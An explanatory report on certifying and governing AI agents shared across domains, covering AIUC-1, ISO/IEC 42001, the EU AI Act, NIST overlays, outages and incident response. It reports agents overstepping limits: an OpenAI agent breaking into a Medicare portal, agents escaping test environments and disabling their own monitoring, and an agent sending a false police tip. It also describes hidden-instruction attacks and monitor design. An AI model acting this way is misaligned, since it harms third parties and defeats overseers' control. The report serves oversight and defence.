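They also leave open how to balance safety against usefulness, since a layer that blocked every action would satisfy its contract. When the team adopts a new model, it can keep the structure of the contracts but has to estimate all the probabilities again.

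### One framework for all domains, or only narrow agents?

Al-Refai and colleagues, of Texas A&M University, call the trustworthiness of agents "one problem observed from four vantage points". They point out that test results for an agent that helps run a power grid and for one that plans a drone's flight currently have no common unit of evidence. They want graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry, where stricter grades apply to functions whose failure would do more harm. They would compare domains by the consequences of an action, the time available to respond, how much humans oversee the agent, and how exposed its tools and memory are.

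Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon reach the more restrictive conclusion that general-purpose agents "remain too risky" for companies that cannot tolerate a serious incident, even when the agents broadly follow common-sense expectations. Engineers can list the rules in advance only if the agent has a fixed range of tasks and a limited set of tools.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Al-Refai and colleagues found that the most credible systems in all four of their fields had bounded autonomy, and they do not consider unrestricted agents viable in any critical infrastructure. Hong and colleagues classify an agent as general or domain-specific by its tasks and tools, not by its model. The narrow agents in their experiments ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are general models.

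By that definition, a general core is a domain-specific agent if its only tools are for disconnecting an office laptop, alerting a nurse and calling the person on duty. It would become a general-purpose agent if someone gave it a command shell or open access to the internet, because nobody could then list everything it might do. The hospital therefore has to treat each new tool as a change to the safety case, even if the core and the existing rules stay the same.

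A narrow domain layer addresses the Carnegie Mellon objection for actions that pass through the policy engine. It is much less effective for advice, because an agent with read-only access to a patient's record can still recommend the wrong drug.

The Texas A&M proposal needs more than narrow layers. Domains can share the core and engine parts of a safety case now if they describe tasks, versions and failures in the same terms. A common grade is harder because it would require a common scale of harm, which the sectors' existing ratings do not provide. A shared format for evidence is therefore a more realistic first step, and it would let a hospital see exactly which claims from a warehouse or an office it could reuse.

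## Standards and certificates for agents

Few hospitals have the staff to examine a supplier's whole safety case, so many will ask for a certificate instead. A certificate records that a named body found certain requirements met on a certain date. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover an organisation's procedures, AIUC-1 certificates cover one agent's controls and test results, and assessments under the EU AI Act cover conformity with that law.

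| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An accredited certification body | AIUC, a private company, after an audit by a firm it has accredited | The provider itself for most listed uses; an authorised outside assessor for many regulated products |
| What the assessor examines | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, corrections | Documents, technical controls and the agent's response to attacks | Risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, security |
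| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly checks | One year, with tests every three months | Up to four or five years for an outside assessor's certificate; a substantial change requires a new assessment |
| What it does not show | That any particular agent behaves safely | That the agent is safe with other tools, instructions or tasks | That the system is safe for a purpose the provider did not declare |

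### ISO/IEC 42001: how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation assesses the effects of its AI systems, names people responsible for them and corrects the problems it finds.

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Accreditation for the standard is still new. According to Sensiba, an American accounting firm, the US accreditor ANAB granted its first in September 2024. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that two years later, the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certification bodies.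 Buyers should check that a certificate comes from an accredited body, because unaccredited firms can sell them too.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certification bodies on auditors' competence, impartiality and conflicts of interest (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). India's accreditor applies it in criteria that also require certifiers to define technical areas by AI risk and business domain, so that they send auditors who know the field. NABCB (2026) gives the example of healthcare clients, which may use specialised models, such as one for cancer care, instead of generic ones. A hospital that instead runs a general agent core needs an auditor who understands both hospitals and general agents.

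The standard's main limit is that it sets no maximum failure rate. A supplier could follow its own procedures and still sell an agent that fails in one emergency out of 20, if those procedures allow it. The certificate also covers only the part of the organisation named in its scope statement, which may leave out the team that maintains the core.

### AIUC-1: the controls and tests of one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose founders include former Anthropic staff, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC presents the framework as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. AIUC-1 also covers risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions and unauthorised actions, and has more than 50 controls across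 six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor, describes the procedure:

1. The supplier chooses which agents to put forward, usually starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC staff collect policies and technical documents and look for gaps.
3. AIUC staff work with the supplier to close the gaps.
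4. AIUC attacks the agent and records invented facts, leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output.
5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates five to ten weeks for organisations that already have AI governance in place. After that, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and the auditor returns once a year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two AIUC-1 certificates may be based on different requirements.

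myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces the requirement most relevant to an agent that acts. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent's tool calls take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. The supplier must keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence.

Other controls are easier to satisfy. Zeltser warns that documents alone can be enough for some of the controls on safety and society, where assessors have to use judgement. CompliancePoint's wording supports this, since suppliers may "implement or document" guardrails against the use of their agents in cyber-attacks, and a document does not show that a guardrail works.

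The number of tests also has to be interpreted. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts, produce harmful content or obey hidden instructions. The announcement gives no pass rate. If an agent passed all of 900 tests drawn at random from real use, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300, at 95 per cent confidence. If 225 of those tests involved hidden instructions, the upper limit for that kind of attack would be about 1 in 75. Neither limit applies to real attackers, because they choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random.

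KPMG names Fin (customer service), Harvey (legal work), Cursor (programming) and Lovable (building apps) among the other certified companies. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. All of these products do office work, so their certificates add evidence about agents in business software but not about robots or patient care.

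### Who checks the certifier?

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns money when its customers pass has a reason to make passing easier. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating, where agencies are paid by the companies they rate. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

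Another problem is that AIUC, according to Schellman's account of the procedure, helps suppliers close their gaps and then tests the result. International rules forbid certifiers of management systems from consulting for the organisations they certify. Schellman does no consulting, but it does not run the test attacks either.

The checks on AIUC are weaker than those on ISO certifiers. AIUC accredits its own auditors, and suppliers choose among them. According to Zeltser, auditors compete for repeat business, which has damaged the credibility of SOC 2 reports. More competing auditors have entered the market since Schellman. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of operational controls, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, cautions that the standard is a single small company's commercial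 initiative.

Endorsements are not always independent either. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, began letting certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. The alliance also names itself among the standard's technical contributors (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). When KPMG announced its certificate, it also joined the consortium that helps shape the standard.

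The founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because if AIUC certifies and insures a dangerous agent, it loses money when the agent does damage. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, goes further, arguing that an insurer who puts a price on leaks and invented facts will discipline companies faster than any framework document. Investors have put $40 million into the idea.

The reply is partly persuasive, especially for common and costly mistakes such as data leaks. But an insurer can profit from covering an unsafe agent if it charges enough for the risk. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, and the insurer can set the premium high enough to make a profit. Policies also have limits and exclusions. Neely mentions the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy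 paid at most $10 million would bear a twentieth of that loss. The insurer's incentive to prevent harm is weakest when the harm is rare and severe, which is the kind a hospital most needs to prevent.

The share of applicants that fail would be useful evidence, as would an outside body with power over the scheme. In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. An established professional body may well improve the audits, but the central conflict remains unless the partnership also changes who runs the tests and who sells the insurance.

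Independent assessors would not settle every question. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, replayed the transcript of an attack by Claude Mythos 5 on a software project. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays and newer models in 0 to 13 per cent. Anthropic doubted that the newer models attacked less often because they recognised a test, while the institute considered this unclear. A certification scheme has to decide in advance how to handle such disagreements between competent assessors.

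### From a help desk to a hospital

Suppose a supplier's agent has an AIUC-1 certificate for customer service, and a hospital wants to use the same core to respond to security alarms. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a customer service agent may read customer data, call tools, start workflows and pass cases to staff. The hospital's agent would do similar things with different tools, and the certificate's value depends on which part of it the hospital relies on.

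The audit of the supplier is the most reusable part. If the supplier keeps good logs, names the people responsible and has a plan for failures, the hospital benefits too. The attack tests are less reusable. A core that resisted hidden instructions in customers' messages may also resist them in security alerts, but Cartagena and Teixeira found large differences between fields for the same model. The tool tests are almost impossible to reuse because nobody tested the tools for disconnecting a laptop or alerting a nurse.

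Schellman describes AIUC-1 as an assessment of specific deployments, so the hospital's version of the agent could be assessed separately. That assessment would test whether the agent stays within its permissions, but it would not replace medical device approval or evidence that the agent's advice suits the hospital's patients.

Buyers may wrongly assume that the certificate covers the agent they are buying. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to submit, including which tools, data and setting. A supplier might then advertise its agent as certified when the audit covered a version with two tools and a hospital is buying one with ten. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

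Brinsa similarly argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and that a change to any of them should reopen it. Under this approach, a shared core would need separate approval in each domain. Brinsa bases the argument on an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, but a spam filter caught the message.

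### The EU AI Act: when the buyer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The category depends on what the finished system is for, so a general model is not automatically high-risk.

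The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, including risk management, technical documentation, logging, and a design that lets people oversee the system. A deployer can become the provider. Suppose a hospital buys a general assistant and writes instructions that turn it into a tool for ranking emergency patients:

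1. The assistant was not high-risk when the hospital bought it.
2. The hospital has changed its purpose to one on the Act's list, so it is now high-risk.
3. The hospital becomes the provider of the new system and takes on the provider's duties.
4. The original supplier must cooperate, for example by giving the hospital the information and technical access it needs.
5. That duty to hand over documentation does not apply if the supplier had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

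A supplier's terms are worth checking before anyone signs a contract, because they can forbid high-risk uses, as some AI companies' terms do. A hospital that goes ahead with such a use anyway may have all of the provider's duties but little of the evidence it needs to fulfil them. Developers of general-purpose models must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. That information helps, but it can't cover the hospital's own instructions and tools.

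A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A firm that buys a certified tool, renames it and sells it to clinics could therefore take on more responsibility than it expects, although a contract can divide the work differently.

For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity, with no outside assessment required. AI in regulated products generally goes through the assessment that already applies to the product, often by a notified body, which is an assessor approved by a national authority. The CE mark looks much the same under either procedure, so a buyer should ask which one the supplier used.

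An agent's legal category does not always match the harm it could cause. The EU AI Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent used only to contain intrusions may therefore avoid the high-risk category, even if it could disconnect a login server that the whole hospital depends on. The hospital should use its own impact profile to decide how much evidence to demand.

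In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties. The dates are now:

- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models began. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.
- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk systems in the listed uses, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned.

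In December 2026, a supplier may already have to provide information about its model, but it has no legal duty to show conformity with the high-risk rules. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now should ask the supplier to commit in writing to showing conformity by a set date, and should ask for the right to end the contract if the supplier misses that date.

### American work on agents

In the United States, federal work on agents has so far produced guidance and drafts. A slide from Schlenoff's 2026 keynote for a summit of ANSI, the American standards organisation, reads, "No consensus standards yet exist for agents." It lists several general AI standards and guides, including ISO/IEC 42001, but none written for agents.

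NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched its agent initiative in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out plans to support industry-led standards, encourage shared protocols for agents to work together, and fund research on agents' identity and security. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on its identity paper by 2 April, and planned listening sessions for individual sectors. In May, GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported on a project to lower barriers to agents in fields including healthcare and finance. A CAISI official said that buyers need to be able to tell which system best suits their use.

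The initiative's most practical results so far are the papers on identity and delegation. They help a company design an agent's permissions, but no company can get a certificate for following them.

**Control overlays.** NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already use, by writing overlays, which are versions tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that people writing an overlay can select controls, change them, add guidance and fill in values, such as how often someone must review access rights. A hospital that already uses the catalogue could then add an agent without starting a separate security programme.

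In January, NIST (2026) planned an overview, NISTIR 8605, and four further volumes:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| 8605A | Predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail |
| 8605B | Generative AI |
| 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| 8605D | Agents, working alone or together |

NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and volume A by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. When it updated the project's page on 20 October, the latest overlay text there was still the January outline for predictive AI. The volume on agents, 8605D, has not been published even as a draft, so no supplier can truthfully claim to comply with it yet.

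The outline applies least privilege to services, models and data pipelines as well as to users, and proposes controls for logging, system changes and fail-safe procedures. These measures closely match those an agent needs at the tool boundary.

The overlay also assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact rating under FIPS 199. This matters to hospitals because an agent that can affect an infusion pump would normally rate high and need stricter controls than the overlay starts from. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it. The overlays concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They can help keep an intruder out of a patient's record, but they do not address whether the agent recommends the right drug.

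An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The overlay project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. CAISI became CAISSI. Agencies have not changed older documents, so anyone looking for guidance has to search under both the old and new names.

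The change affects only wording and does not indicate how capable a system is. Even a simple program that predicts equipment failures is now an "SI system" in federal language. The abbreviation can also confuse readers of SP 800-53, where "SI" already stood for a family of controls on system and information integrity, such as SI-17, which covers fail-safe procedures.

On 9 November, NIST published a related draft under the new terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them. It is open for comment until 18 December. NIST planned to build the overlays by matching attacks listed in the previous edition to security controls. Shared names for attacks would also let an office and a hospital compare their test results, even though they need different safeguards.

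### Standards that cross sectors

Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 predate proposals to use language models in safety equipment. ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by how it is used and how well engineers can assure it.

The report distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that can only influence the function indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough that it cannot affect the function. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III.

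A general agent core would be hard to place above class III because nobody can fully specify how it will respond. A robot with runtime assurance avoids this problem by keeping the core out of the safety function. That separation needs its own evidence, for example that the core cannot change the controller's speed limit, because changing it would affect the safety function.

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot be certified as conforming to it. ISO and IEC plan to include requirements in a follow-up, TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. None of these documents replaces the separate rules for robots and medical devices.

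Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to:

- assess the risks beforehand and limit them, for example by restricting an agent's tools and access;
- make named people accountable, with human approval at important points;
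- use technical controls throughout, including tests before launch and monitoring afterwards;
- give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

The framework applies to every sector and suits a shared core well, because it starts with the agent's setting and permissions. But it is voluntary and offers no certificate, so if a company says it follows the framework, a buyer would have to ask for the evidence.

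### What a buyer can ask for

None of these schemes certifies one agent core for use in several domains. ISO/IEC 42001 can cover a company that works in all of them, but it doesn't certify the core. AIUC-1 can cover agents in different fields, but what each certificate covers depends on its scope. Under the EU AI Act, using the core for a new purpose can create a new high-risk system with a new provider. Aviation has a practice of accepting evidence for a reusable component, but no equivalent exists yet for agents.

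A hospital buying an agent to respond to security alarms could use the questions below. A company in another sector would need to replace the row on patients with one on its own rules.

| Question | Document that answers it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier manage its AI responsibly? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, with its scope statement | Nobody has tested the agent |
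| Has an outsider attacked this agent? | AIUC-1 audit report and the latest quarterly results | The tests may not include the hospital's tools, and AIUC has a financial interest |
| Which version did the assessor examine? | The report's list of models, tools, instructions and data flows | Anything that has changed since |
| Who is the provider under EU law? | The supplier's statement of intended purpose, its terms of use and the hospital's own legal assessment | High-risk duties have not begun, and a new purpose can make the hospital the provider |
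| Are the agent's permissions narrow enough? | The hospital's own access rules and tests of the policy engine | NIST has not published its overlay for agents |
| Can the agent interfere with safety equipment? | Evidence that the equipment is separate, and its safety integrity or performance level | Neither establishes that the agent's plans are sensible |
| Is it safe for these patients? | Medical device approval where the law requires it, and the hospital's safety case | Results from other hospitals may not apply |
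| Who pays if it causes harm? | The contract and the insurance policy, including limits and exclusions | Money cannot reverse an injury |
| What happens when the core changes? | A contract that requires notice, new test results and a way back to the old version | The next quarterly test may come weeks after the change |

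## Updates, incidents and withdrawal of the shared core

A safety case or certificate describes the core at the time of assessment. Afterwards, the supplier may change the core, an attacker may find a flaw in it, or a government may order the supplier to switch it off. When several domains share a core, any of these events can affect all of them at once.

Suppose a company runs agents in four domains, and each core has a 5 per cent chance of a long outage each year. With four separate cores that fail independently, the chance of at least one such outage in a year is 18.5 per cent, but the chance that all four cores have one is only about six in a million. With a shared core, the chance of any outage falls to 5 per cent, but every outage stops the agents in all four domains. A plan to lend office staff to the hospital ward during an outage would then fail, because the office would have lost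 its agent too.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of advanced models could disrupt several essential services and worsen existing weaknesses in other domains. They are writing about loss of human control, but an ordinary mistake can spread just as widely. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* describes how CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted airlines, banks and retailers without any attack.

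### Updating the core one domain at a time

1. **Pin the version.** Each domain requests a named version of the model and the loop, and its log records which version handled each task. A supplier may change a model without changing its name, so the team also runs a fixed set of test tasks every day and investigates if the results shift.
2. **List the assumptions the change touches.** The team goes through the safety case claim by claim and marks the evidence that came from the old version.
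3. **Rerun each domain's tests**, using that domain's own tools, instructions and data. If the agent is part of a medical device, its maker also checks whether the predetermined change control plan covers the update.
4. **Release to the lowest-impact domain first**, and move to the next only when the results meet limits set in advance.
5. **Keep a way back.** The old version stays available with its matching instructions and rules, and the team rehearses the return. It also keeps a copy of the agent's memory from before the update, in case the new version saves notes that mislead the old one.

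The second step is the easiest to do badly, because a new model can undermine evidence about parts of the system that have not changed. The table assumes that the supplier replaces the model but does not change the loop.

| Claim in the safety case | Does the old evidence still count? |
|---|---|
| The core names the wrong device in fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts | No, the team needs 2,995 new test alerts with no error |
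| The loop stops within a second of a stop command | Probably, but a short test should confirm it |
| The engine refuses any request that the rules do not permit | Yes, if the engine and its rules are the same |
| No route bypasses the engine | Only in part, because a more capable model may find a route that the old one never tried |
| Doctors catch most errors in the agent's drafts | No, the new model may make different errors or word them more convincingly |

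Releasing an update to the office agent first limits the harm if the update is bad, but detecting the problem there takes a long time. In the earlier example, the office agent handled 1,000 tasks a day and failed on 50 tasks in 100,000. Over 20 days, the old version would fail about 10 times and a version twice as bad about 20 times. If the team stops the release at 16 failures, it has an 84 per cent chance of stopping the worse version and a 5 per cent chance of stopping one that is no worse than before.

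The same test would take far longer, about 200 days, to detect a doubling of the failure rate in emergencies, because the office has only about one emergency a day and the old version fails in 5 per cent of them. The hospital therefore has to run its own emergency trials before it switches to the new version, however well the office release has gone.

Some updates cannot wait 20 days because they fix a flaw that attackers are already using. The team can install these updates early and reduce the agent's permissions until the tests are complete. For example, the hospital's agent could be allowed to read records but not draft orders.

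### Sudden loss in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

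Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return the next day. Customers had gone without the models for 19 days.

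The order named two models, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, so a customer that had kept an older version pinned and tested could have continued using it. A contract requiring notice would not have helped, because the supplier had no notice to pass on. Employing only Americans would not have helped a hospital either. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the government's current powers as a licensing system in practice, which suggests that customers should plan for another such order.

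A fallback has to last for weeks as well as cover the first hour.

| | First hour | Next three weeks | Prepare beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pump alarms go straight to nurses; staff take over every unfinished task | Staff handle urgent work by hand and postpone the rest | A list of open tasks that staff can read without the agent; trained cover |
| Factory | Robots finish or stop under their own safety controllers | Robots run fixed programs, or people do the work | Stored programs, spare shifts, a site that can run while disconnected |
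| Security team | Fixed scripts disconnect ordinary laptops; people watch the login server | A second model reads the logs | A tested model on equipment the team controls |

The hospital's main difficulty is staffing. If its agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and each would take a person six minutes, replacing it takes 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 extra people. If only a fifth of the tasks are urgent, three people can cover them. The hospital has to decide before an outage which tasks are urgent. It also needs to find work the agent left half-finished, such as a scan that it recommended in a note but had not yet ordered.

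A factory's robots can keep moving safely without the core if their motion limits run on the robots themselves, but people still have to coordinate the work. Security Magazine quotes a consultant who begins emergency exercises by taking away a client's email, chat and status page, and finds that most organisations then cannot cope. The same commentary notes that CISA is telling operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to disconnect their industrial systems from third parties. A factory that can work while disconnected can also work without a remote language model.

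The security team may lose the core during an attack, while intruders who use other models keep theirs. In a self-assessment, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a team could switch to model capacity it controls, without having to buy it first, if its provider refused to process evidence during an incident. An open-weight model on the team's own machines would meet that need, since no supplier can switch it off remotely. However, it is usually weaker, and the team has to test it as a new core before relying on it.

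### Withdrawing the core deliberately

An organisation may also find a flaw and have to switch off the core. A single switch that cuts off the model everywhere would be dangerous, because a robot may be holding a load or an agent may be halfway through a password change. The company-wide order should instead start each domain's stop routine. Administrators can then revoke the identities bound to the flawed version, save the logs and hand unfinished tasks to staff.

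Robert Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare for containment decisions in advance by listing every account and key that an AI system uses, mapping where its data goes, and writing down how it fails. He also recommends a decision tree that records what staff can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing.

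The same flaw in the shared core can call for different responses in different domains. Suppose a hidden instruction can make the core request any action. A hospital may decide that the engine checking the agent's requests will still refuse the dangerous ones, and keep the agent running with fewer tools. A domain that relies on the agent's advice has no such protection and should stop using the agent until the supplier fixes the flaw.

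### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

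The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

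| Date | Who learned of it | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, from a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody new: OpenAI emails Services Australia, but the message goes unnoticed | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff, in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The same staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
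| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security bodies | About 92 |
| By 24 September | The public | 97 |

The last date comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), which also reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) reports that Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

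Most of the delay came before OpenAI emailed the agency. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The agency then lost a day and a half because the email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency's security operations centre works around the clock. The email described a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw existed. OpenAI would probably have got a faster response by phoning a named person and saying that an agent had already used the flaw.

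The breach also crossed sectors in a way that ordinary supplier contracts do not cover. A technology company's internal agent damaged the security of a health agency, which could have happened whether or not the agency was a customer. A hospital could be harmed in the same way even if it used no AI. Every organisation with a public website therefore needs a monitored address for reports of such breaches, and an AI company needs current contacts outside its own industry.

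### The ten practices and what a deployer can use

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on incidents of this kind, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though its practices "may also apply to deployers". NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The right-hand column below adapts the ten practices to a hospital or factory.

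| Stage | Practice | A deployer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give narrow access, allow only listed network addresses, and expect the agent to find any misconfiguration |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational readiness | Agree severity scores, run drills, and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Review unusual requests, including those the engine refused |
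| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant test events and see whether an alarm follows |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep each request with its facts, decision and core version; secure a right to the supplier's logs |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Start the domain's own stop routine |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the failed test, then have a senior manager decide on the restart |
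| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Phone patients' clinicians, customers or neighbouring companies |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Keep a list of regulators with their deadlines |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish enough for other users of the core to check their own systems |

The guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, so that a test environment is deleted after each run. This advice suits a laboratory better than a hospital, which has to keep its record system, though an agent that writes and runs code could still do so in a temporary environment.

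The definition of an incident also needs to be broader. The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its limits or human oversight, such as moving machinery or making payments without authorisation. It excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instruction, because these count as instructed. It also excludes cases where an agent recommends the wrong drug while obeying every rule, because no control has been breached. A patient may suffer the same injury in all three cases, so a hospital needs one reporting system for all of them.

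Practice 4 is especially important because agents have weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026). No agent's credentials should give access to a monitor's settings, and someone outside the team that runs the agent should have to approve any change to them. The monitor should also send a regular signal to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

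*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance cautions against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because they have too much data for people to read. Most deployers have far less data. A hospital's policy engine already records each request in a fixed format, so ordinary software can count refusals and people can read the unusual ones.

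The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would have been a useful warning of this kind. If a monitor had detected it immediately and stopped the run, the agent would not have reached the Medicare portal.

### People outside the contract

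Parnes (2026) objects in a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do address affected parties in practice 8 and in their advice to open channels for outside reports. But because the practices are voluntary, a victim cannot insist on any of them. The company whose agent caused the damage usually has the best records of it, and also has the most to lose from disclosing them.

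Mandatory reporting would close only part of this gap. A planned US rule would require critical infrastructure providers to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed its September target and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The duty would also fall on the infrastructure provider, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed, so a 72-hour limit on the victim would not have shortened the first 83 days of the Medicare case.

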